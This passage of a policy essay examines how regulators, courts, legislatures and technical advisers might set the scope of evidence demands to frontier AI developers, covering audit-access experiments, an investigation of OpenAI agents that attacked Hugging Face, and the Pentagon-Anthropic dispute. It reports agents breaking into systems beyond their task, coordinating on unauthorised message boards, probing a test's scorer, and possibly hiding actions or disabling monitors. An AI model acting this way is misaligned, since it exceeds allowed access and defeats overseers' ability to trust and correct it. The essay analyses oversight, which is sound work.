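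With white-box access, an assessor can read the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces an answer. These may differ between a lie and an honest mistake even when the wording is the same. An assessor who has the weights can also retrain the model to see whether it had been performing below its ability. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that the researchers had hidden in it, while a team with only API access did not. But they also cite work in which white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

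Logs show how the model behaved in ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test. If an agent switched off a monitor while fixing a bug, the log may be the only evidence. But a log covers only what the company chose to record, and an agent may try to alter it to hide what it did.

Training records show what the developer rewarded. If the automatic graders gave full marks to agents that cheated without getting caught, the developer was in effect teaching concealment, and a regulator could learn this before the model deceived anyone. The records cannot show what the model learned, so an assessor would also want tests. A regulator that demanded only "all test results concerning deception" would get evidence on one of Apollo's four claims and very little on the other three.

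### How much access an auditor needs

Developers resist giving access to their models because it may expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this access matters to an audit, and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of it. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many of the model's answers it received, and, as a measure of computing power, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

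In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, as an auditor might do for a model that approves loans. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that give a yes-or-no answer, with gaps of different sizes between the groups. The probe had between 4 and 100 answers for each estimate, and between 500 and 200,000 parameters. More answers reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for the larger probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Giving the probe access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the classifier's answers, and an auditor's main difficulty is having too few of them.

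The manipulation task assumed a dishonest developer. The auditor asks for the model's answer to one input, and the developer returns the model's answer to a different input, which could make a biased model look fair. For each of 1,500 classifiers, the researchers chose a substitute input as similar as possible to the original, but on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so that the reply looked plausible.

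They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Probes given only the yes or no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of answers. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but only when the probe had more than the yes or no answers. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is too low for a regulator to rely on alone, though the average includes probes that had almost no data.

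The lie-detection task used four existing language models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a true-or-false question it normally got right. The probes had between 100 and 3,000 transcripts and between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters.

Access again mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. That layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given a single layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92. A probe given both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. With all the transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. But results differed considerably between models. With the reply text alone,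 probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and the deeper layers continued to help on Mistral.

The researchers then tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user with harmful intentions asks. The average score for the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More training data generally lowered these scores slightly, and more access also lowered them for some kinds of lie, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind.

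Frontier developers could fairly object that most of this concerns toy models. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had 56 hidden units. The researchers also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, but nobody will give an auditor thousands of replies from an unreleased model already labelled as honest or lies. Their charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are. They did not test access to weights, training data or logs, or let the auditor choose each question based on the previous answer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not represent all audits, and that other methods might achieve more with the same resources.

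The order of importance is therefore more useful than the exact figures. An official checking for discrimination could reasonably give up inside access in return for many answers, and the company might welcome the trade. It would not help an official who suspects the company of swapping the answers, because the extra answers could be swapped too. Article 92 of the AI Act allows both kinds of access, but whoever drafts the request has to know which suspicion they are investigating. Setting one level of access for every model would also be risky, given how much Mistral and Gemma differed.

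### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside experts who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to agree the scope with OpenAI, the company they were investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for their analysis.

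The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled questions from a proposal METR had published the day before. The Decoder reported that the proposal's central questions were what "motives" lay behind such misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. The agreement, however, excluded the part about training. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

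OpenAI also set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator rights over one of its internal systems on 26 June, but the investigators had no mandate to check this claim. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising its systems after 13 July, but anything before 26 June or after 13 July was out of scope.

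About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the agents had written. They could not rerun the model in the same situation with one detail changed, which is how a researcher would normally test an explanation of its behaviour.

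For their first two visits, the investigators had around 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this evidence in a draft report. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report. To check how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A lawyer could have demanded "all relevant transcripts" on the first day, but would probably not have known how to check whether OpenAI had supplied them all.

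The experts could not read all the material themselves. There were over 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. A regulator might prefer to use another developer's model, though OpenAI would surely object to a rival's system reading its transcripts.

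OpenAI first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking test. But the investigators found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly.

OpenAI had no right to redact the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

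To their credit, they also admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting and redacting. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason for this worry.

### The dispute over publication

Developers were used to approving what their evaluators published. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that findings from pre-release tests needed its approval before publication, and that it had the final say on the content of its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A year later, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

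In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access that staff have. He said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman also promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 22 September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. These included time for the developer to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This condition is reasonable for a security flaw.

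However, Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Three days later, one of the sources said, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

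Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. Its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, had not yet settled what it could see or how it would report. OpenAI said it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

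From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, working under escort on OpenAI's devices. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

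Redaction is difficult because the same text is often both the secret and the evidence. For example, the way a company trained a model may be its most valuable secret and also the reason the model cheats. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Confidentiality terms would not normally stop a regulator from demanding the 61-page report by name, and the regulator could then use the experts' work without repeating it.

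### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised them some of the resources its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree the task requires.

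| Assessor | Subject | Main limits reported |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff the team may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement on scope |
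| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. The subject is well chosen because everyone who reads OpenAI's safety claims depends on those tests. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines, so it can follow up whatever it finds there.

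The critics mostly compared the terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

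A list of approved contacts seriously restricts an investigator, because the person who knows about a problem is often someone the company would not have thought of. Employees may also hesitate to speak because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched assessors bargain over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised the access.

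Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring test because readers will at least know where information is missing.

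Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, and that an investigation is not truly independent when its subject sets so many of the terms. thezvi welcomed the programme as a start but noted that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That omission would matter most to a regulator, which mainly has to establish whether the company did what the law or its own published policy required. The assessments instead address good research questions about how models behave and how well OpenAI can detect that behaviour.

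### Reviews that a regulator requires

British financial regulators have long been able to use outside experts without letting the firm under review choose the questions. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accountancy firm or law firm. The FCA might do this when it suspects that a bank's checks for money laundering are weak but lacks the staff to review thousands of accounts itself.

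The regulator chooses between two ways of appointing the reviewer. FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains that either the firm proposes a candidate and signs the contract once the regulator approves, or the regulator signs the contract itself. The firm pays in both cases, as FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* confirms, and the regulator always sets the scope. FCA rules also require the firm to assist the reviewer and, if it makes the appointment, to include certain terms in the contract.

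The regulator used the power 31 times in the financial year 2025/26. It appointed the reviewer itself in 5 cases and let the firm do so in the other 26. It evidently thinks that a firm can usually choose and pay its own reviewer without compromising the review, as long as the regulator writes the questions and can reject the choice. Being paid by the firm still puts some pressure on a reviewer, who may hope for other work from it, and this is presumably one reason the regulator keeps the option of appointing reviewers directly.

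OpenAI's arrangement differs mainly in who sets the questions. OpenAI selected the assessors, as a bank often does, but it also negotiated the scope with each, and no public authority could add a question or insist on one that OpenAI had refused. After the Hugging Face attack, a regulator with a power like section 166 could have told the same METR and Redwood researchers to find out how training had produced the behaviour. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would fall between the two, because developers would hire them but the law would define what they had to judge.

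The 19 such reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost 47.6 million pounds, or about 2.5 million each, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a small company could not. Finding reviewers is the larger difficulty. Eleven firms carried out the 31 reviews, in an industry with many more consultancies. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model, and OpenAI already has agreements with four of them. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A regulator would need similar rules, because the best-qualified reviewer of a developer may well have worked for that developer recently.

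## Who should set the scope

Four bodies could decide what evidence a developer must hand over: the legislature, the regulator, a court, or technical advisers who know how developers build models and keep records. The case for each depends on how much one values democratic authority, speed, knowledge, independence from the developer and protection against abuse. None of the four does well on all of these.

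### The legislature lists the evidence

The first argument for a statutory list is democratic authority. Making a company hand over its records is a serious use of state power, so people whom voters can remove should decide how far it goes. With a list, a developer can also know before training a model which records to keep. Finally, a list protects against abuse, because officials who can collect only what is on it cannot demand more from a company that has annoyed the government. If these arguments are right, the legislature should name the evidence and the regulator should only collect it.

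The main difficulty is that legislators have to write the list years before anyone uses it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that good testing takes many judgement calls that depend on the system and its setting, and that Congress could not specify them in advance. The paper concerns the US government's own use of AI, but the same point applies here. Legislators finished drafting the AI Act in 2024 and California's law a year later, and in both cases they had little reason to think of message boards on which agents coordinate an attack.

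Defenders of a list can answer that it need not be so specific. A legislature can name categories, such as "records of what a model did", and let someone else update the details. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can amend the annexes that set out the contents of the technical file, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. But the broader the category, the more often an official has to decide whether a particular record belongs in it, and a list was supposed to remove that discretion. This objection does not refute the premise about democratic authority, but that premise does not require a list, because a legislature also exercises its authority when it passes a broad standard that it can repeal.

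### The regulator decides under a broad standard

Investigators often learn what to ask next from the last answer. The European Commission asked developers general questions about security in August 2026 and more specific ones about agents in November. A regulator can revise its questions within weeks, while a legislature might need a year to amend a list in a statute, and in that time a developer may delete logs or retire a model. A regulator that questions every developer also learns how each one keeps records and can notice when one company's answer is less detailed than the rest. Although its officials are not elected, they apply a standard that elected representatives wrote.

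A standard broad enough to cover unforeseen evidence also lets an official with a grudge ask for nearly everything. Even a demand that a court later cancels takes the company months of legal work and discourages its staff from criticising the government. The usual reply is that the official must give reasons and a judge can examine them, as one did after the FTC sent its demand to Media Matters.

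That reply is fairly good against demands that go too far, but it does not help when a regulator asks for too little, perhaps for fear of losing a developer's goodwill. The developer will not appeal against a narrow demand, and outsiders usually have no right to.

### A court approves each demand

Courts now mostly see the demands that companies resist. A stricter system would make the regulator apply to a judge first, as police do for a search warrant. The judge works for neither the developer nor the agency, and would rule before anything is disclosed. The timing matters because an official who has read a company's training methods will still know them if a court later rejects the demand. Review would also not depend on the company objecting. A developer that sells to the government, or needs its permission to build a data centre, may comply with an abusive demand because it is afraid to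 object.

But the judge would know less about the evidence than anyone else involved, and would have little basis for refusing if only the regulator appeared. The American court that approves surveillance for foreign intelligence has refused very few applications, though it has required changes to others, and officials may bring it only their stronger cases. A court that approved almost everything would add delay and make weak demands look more legitimate than they are.

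A more modest version answers much of this objection. The regulator could send written questions without approval, but would need a judge's approval to demand a copy of a model's weights or employees' private messages. The developer could appear at the hearing, and the judge could appoint an expert. Judges would then review the demands where mistakes do the most damage, but the regulator would still set the scope of most demands.

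### Technical advisers decide

The main argument for letting advisers set the scope is that they know which records would answer the question. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they knew how to test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. An official without their training might have accepted the first batch. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues also suggest that the most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor suspects. Advisers also learn of new techniques before legislators do, and they don't have to win elections.

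But choosing evidence is only partly a technical matter. A regulator may learn more from two million raw transcripts than from a sample of 10,000, but the transcripts may also contain customers' secrets and take a lot of work to check. Someone has to decide whether the extra knowledge justifies these drawbacks, and expertise in machine learning doesn't settle how much privacy is worth. Costa, a lecturer at City Law School in London, quotes the EU courts' *Pfizer* judgment: "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". The advisers' independence is also doubtful, because the few groups that can examine a frontier model depend on developers for access.

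A government could address most of the objection by creating a public body of scientists with secure jobs, declared interests and a duty to weigh the burdens of what they ask for. But such a body would be a regulator that employs scientists, so the argument would then support hiring better regulators rather than giving the decision to advisers.

### Three kinds of missing evidence

A developer might train a model, use it to write code for its successor, and never release it. The regulator, the judge and the advisers can do nothing about that model until someone tells them it exists, the circular problem Kwon and Casper described. The legislature can solve this part by requiring developers to report every model above a certain size, including those they don't plan to release. A regulator would still have to follow up with questions.

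Statutory definitions cause trouble when an incident falls just outside them. The attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable incident in California because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. If officials could collect only what the legislature had listed, they would have had to wait for an amendment. The FTC, working under a broad standard, sent its demands about three months later, although it had to treat the attack as a consumer protection matter. A court could not have set a broader scope, because a judge can approve only what the agency has authority to seek. Advisers would have had no reason to consider the injury threshold. The researchers from METR and Redwood wanted to know why the agents carried out the attack, which was worth knowing whether or not anyone was hurt.

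Messages between agents are evidence that no legislature had named. If a statute lists test results, incident reports and risk assessments, a developer could argue that 70,000 messages on an improvised board are none of these. Under Article 91 the Commission could ask for them as "additional information", but only if an official thought of it. A judge would probably find them relevant but would never suggest them. Advisers are most likely to ask for them and to know where else to look. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote on a German wiki, so the owner of that site had evidence that a demand to OpenAI might have missed.

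### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government in open conflict with a developer is a harder test, and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is an example. The military wanted fewer restrictions on its use of the company's models, not disclosure of test results or logs. The dispute is still relevant because it shows what officials may do with broad powers when they are angry with a company, and how well courts can stop them.

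The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn the department told the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said its model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

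On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

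Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. By 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman mentioned only the designation. But President Biden had based his reporting duty for AI developers on the same Act. The statute was general enough that one president could use it to demand test results and another had at least an argument for using it to remove a model's safeguards.

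Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order, calling the measures punitive, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lin (2026) delayed the preliminary injunction for seven days and left the department free to use other suppliers, provided it did so lawfully.

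In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process beforehand, and gone beyond the statute. The only rationale on record was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions.

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person", so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The department had skipped the procedure the law requires before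 a designation, but the court considered this harmless.

The majority's reasoning deserves a fair hearing because Anthropic does train Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a military that relies on a supplier's model has some reason to worry about which ones. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an extract in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thought the full court would probably grant it.

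Suppose that in the week of the quarrel a federal regulator had instead demanded every message Anthropic's employees had written about safeguards and military customers. Under a broad standard, the regulator could have issued the demand the same day, because those messages arguably bear on whether the safeguards work. A statutory list that covered test results but not staff messages would have blocked the demand, unless a majority in Congress shared the president's anger and changed the list. The advisers' answer would have depended on who appointed them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, is part of the executive branch, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that Congress should not rely on it when checking the executive.

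Prior approval by a judge would have protected Anthropic best. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcements, soon enough to restore the company's standing as a supplier, but it would have been too late to protect messages that officials had already read.

The litigation also shows how much a court's protection depends on the legislature's wording. Two courts reached opposite results on largely the same events, mainly because Congress had defined the risk differently in two statutes. Judges also hesitate when officials invoke national security. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a war.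 Courts might defer similarly if officials called a demand for evidence urgent.

Who holds the evidence matters for any demand about military AI. In this case, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or change a model once the department had installed it. The department therefore held the evidence of how Claude behaved in those systems, and even the broadest demand to Anthropic would not have obtained it.

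No single body does well in all four cases:

| Case | Legislature lists | Regulator decides | Court approves | Advisers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used only internally | Good, if the law requires notice | Poor until someone reports the model | Poor, since nobody applies | Poor, unless they already work inside |
| Incident outside the definition | Poor until lawmakers amend it | Good, within the agency's remit | No wider than the agency's remit | Good |
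| Messages between agents | Uncertain, depends on the categories | Good, if officials think to ask | Would approve, would not suggest | Best |
| Government in conflict with the developer | Fairly good, if the list is narrow | Worst | Best, but may defer on security | Depends on who appoints them |

### Legal limits on handing the decision to private experts

American and European law both make it difficult for a government to let advisers such as METR or Apollo issue demands themselves. A government might want to do this because advisers can help when a regulator doesn't know what to ask for.

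In the United States, the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can pass its powers to others. Congress can leave decisions to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. A private body can assist the agency but must remain subordinate to it.

The Supreme Court applied both rules in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies a levy to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private company estimates how much money the scheme will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the rate. Opponents argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had given it to the company. According to *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2025), a panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans found in 2023 that the company was wholly subordinate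 to the FCC. But the full court later struck the scheme down.

The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court held that Congress had sufficiently guided the FCC, and that the FCC had kept every decision for itself and used the company only for non-binding advice. Oyez's case summary adds that the agency appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures.

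By the same reasoning, Congress could let a regulator demand any evidence that bears on catastrophic risk, and could have an outside group propose what to demand. It probably could not let the group issue demands that no official could reject.

The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to the constitutional limit on giving government power to private bodies. They are private, they decide which records they need, and a developer that denies them access faces a daily penalty. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a private horse-racing authority could not constitutionally use its enforcement powers, which included subpoenas, because the FTC had too little control over them. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2025 and told the court to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*. A developer that objected to a verifier's request could make the same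 argument. The bill would be safer from that challenge if it let the Under Secretary overrule individual requests for records, as well as license the verifiers and revoke their licences.

The European rule on delegation comes from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had entrusted a scrap metal subsidy scheme to two private bodies in Brussels, and an Italian steel company challenged their charges. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" (quoted in Mondaq, 2014) because a court can check their use against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion over policy, because that would replace its choices with those of the private bodies, causing "an actual transfer of responsibility" (quoted in *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM*, 2014).

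The Court of Justice has since relaxed the rule. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency, because the legislation limited ESMA's discretion closely enough. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) read the judgment as support for using specialised agencies where a subject needs expertise. Simoncini's *Eroding Meroni* (2025) argues that practice and case law have gradually weakened the doctrine. But ESMA is a public body that the EU legislature created, while the bodies in *Meroni* were private. A non-profit that tests AI models is more like the bodies in *Meroni*, so a court would probably judge its powers more strictly than ESMA's.

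The AI Act complies with this limit, because its scientific panel and outside experts can only advise the Commission or run evaluations that it has ordered. Deciding how to run a test that officials have already approved is close to an executive task, while deciding which developer to investigate, and how deeply, involves discretion. The panel is therefore weak partly because the arrangement has to be lawful. British law has no equivalent doctrine, because Parliament can give a power to whomever it likes, so a British statute could give outside experts more power.

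### Dividing the work

The most defensible arrangement gives each body the task it does best. The legislature sets the limits by statute, advisers propose what evidence to demand, the regulator decides, and courts review its decisions. The EU already comes fairly close to this.

In the case of the agents' messages, the statute would let the regulator demand evidence about escapes from testing, but would require a judge's approval for some things, such as copies of the weights. Advisers would propose demanding the messages, the transcripts of the agents that wrote them and the settings of the test network, and checking at random for missing transcripts. The regulator might accept these proposals but reject a further proposal to demand employees' private chats as too intrusive. If the developer still considered the demand too broad, a court could narrow or cancel it before any penalty was due.

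This approach handles unforeseen incidents and new kinds of evidence much better than a list, and it keeps the final decision with a public official, as both *Consumers' Research* and *Meroni* require. It works for a model that nobody outside the company knows about only if the statute includes a duty to notify.

Dividing the work this way is slower than letting the regulator act alone, because advice and review both take time. A separate power to order preservation would make the delay less harmful. The regulator could tell the developer on the first day to keep everything, and decide later what to collect. The order should specifically require the developer to keep a copy of the model that assessors can run on an isolated machine, because they cannot test a model that the developer has encrypted, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

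In an open conflict, the strength of the arrangement depends on how independent its parts are. If the president can dismiss the head of the agency and the agency chooses the advisers, only Congress and the courts remain independent of the president. Requiring a judge to approve the most intrusive demands in advance would help more than reviewing them afterwards, for the reason Anthropic's hypothetical messages illustrate.

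### When the regulator cannot judge its advisers

The arrangement depends on the regulator understanding the proposals it receives. A regulator that doesn't will sign whatever its advisers send, so the advisers will decide the scope while an official takes the blame. American law does little to prevent this. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's scheme even though the private company's estimates count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The legal test is mostly whether officials have the right to revise the advice, so an agency can pass it without employing anyone able to judge that advice.

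An ignorant regulator will notice more easily when its advisers propose too much disclosure than when they propose too little. The developer's lawyers will complain in detail about an excessive demand, and a judge may agree with them, but the developer has no reason to complain about a demand that is too narrow. An adviser who hopes to work inside OpenAI next year might leave the training records out of a proposal about deceptive behaviour, perhaps without consciously meaning to protect anyone. The regulator would then receive plenty of test results and have no way to tell that the training records, the most revealing evidence, were missing.

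The obvious remedy is to hire experts, and the regulator may need fewer than it first appears. The Institute for Law & AI observes that assessing a claim about a particular system is much easier than writing rules for every system in advance. It proposes a congressional office whose staff could question the validity of outside evaluations, with separate teams for the majority and minority parties. A regulator could likewise keep a small group that could ask an adviser why the proposal leaves out training records. But it would recruit from the same small field as the developers, which pay far more.

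The regulator could also ask a second adviser to propose a scope without seeing the first adviser's proposal, then compare the two. This works best when the advisers have different backgrounds, because two people from the same research group may well overlook the same thing. For example, one might study how models are trained and the other might investigate break-ins to computer networks.

A simpler safeguard is to make advisers list the evidence they considered but left out, and explain each omission. An official who cannot design a test for deception can still ask why an adviser left out training records, and whether that adviser has worked for the company that would have to produce them.

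## What governments now publish about the grounds of their demands

A government that demands evidence from a developer can publish or withhold six things. Suppose a regulator orders a company to hand over the logs of agents that escaped from a test. The legal authority is the statute that lets the regulator do this, and the general criteria are the rules on which companies, models or incidents can lead to such an order. The existence of the demand is the fact that the regulator sent the order to this company. The reasons explain why it chose this company at this time. The evidence supplied is the logs, and the findings are what the regulator concluded from them.

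A developer usually receives one letter giving both the legal authority for a demand and the reasons for it. These letters are not published, so the public often sees only the authority, which is set out in statute. The table compares practice in early December 2026. Its last column covers a nominally voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models before release.

| | European Commission, Article 91 | FTC, civil investigative demand | White House framework |
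|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Published | Published | No statute named |
| General criteria | Published | Published, but very broad | Classified or withheld |
| Existence of a demand | Confirmed, with most recipients unnamed | Usually secret unless the company objects | Known mainly from press reports |
| Reasons | Purpose given to the recipient | Given to the recipient in general terms | Not published |
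| Evidence supplied | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Findings | None announced yet | Published if the agency sues or settles | Government testers have stopped publishing |

### The European Commission's files

The Commission has named only two recipients of its August requests, OpenAI and Anthropic, and has not published the requests themselves.

A 2001 EU regulation lets any EU resident ask the Commission for its documents, which would include the text of a request to a developer. The Commission can refuse if release would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a cartel case, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that these exceptions cover its whole investigation file, without examining each document. The Commission would probably claim the same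 presumption for its files on AI developers. A journalist who asked for the November questions to OpenAI would then have to wait at least until the inquiry ended.

### What the FTC's rules make public

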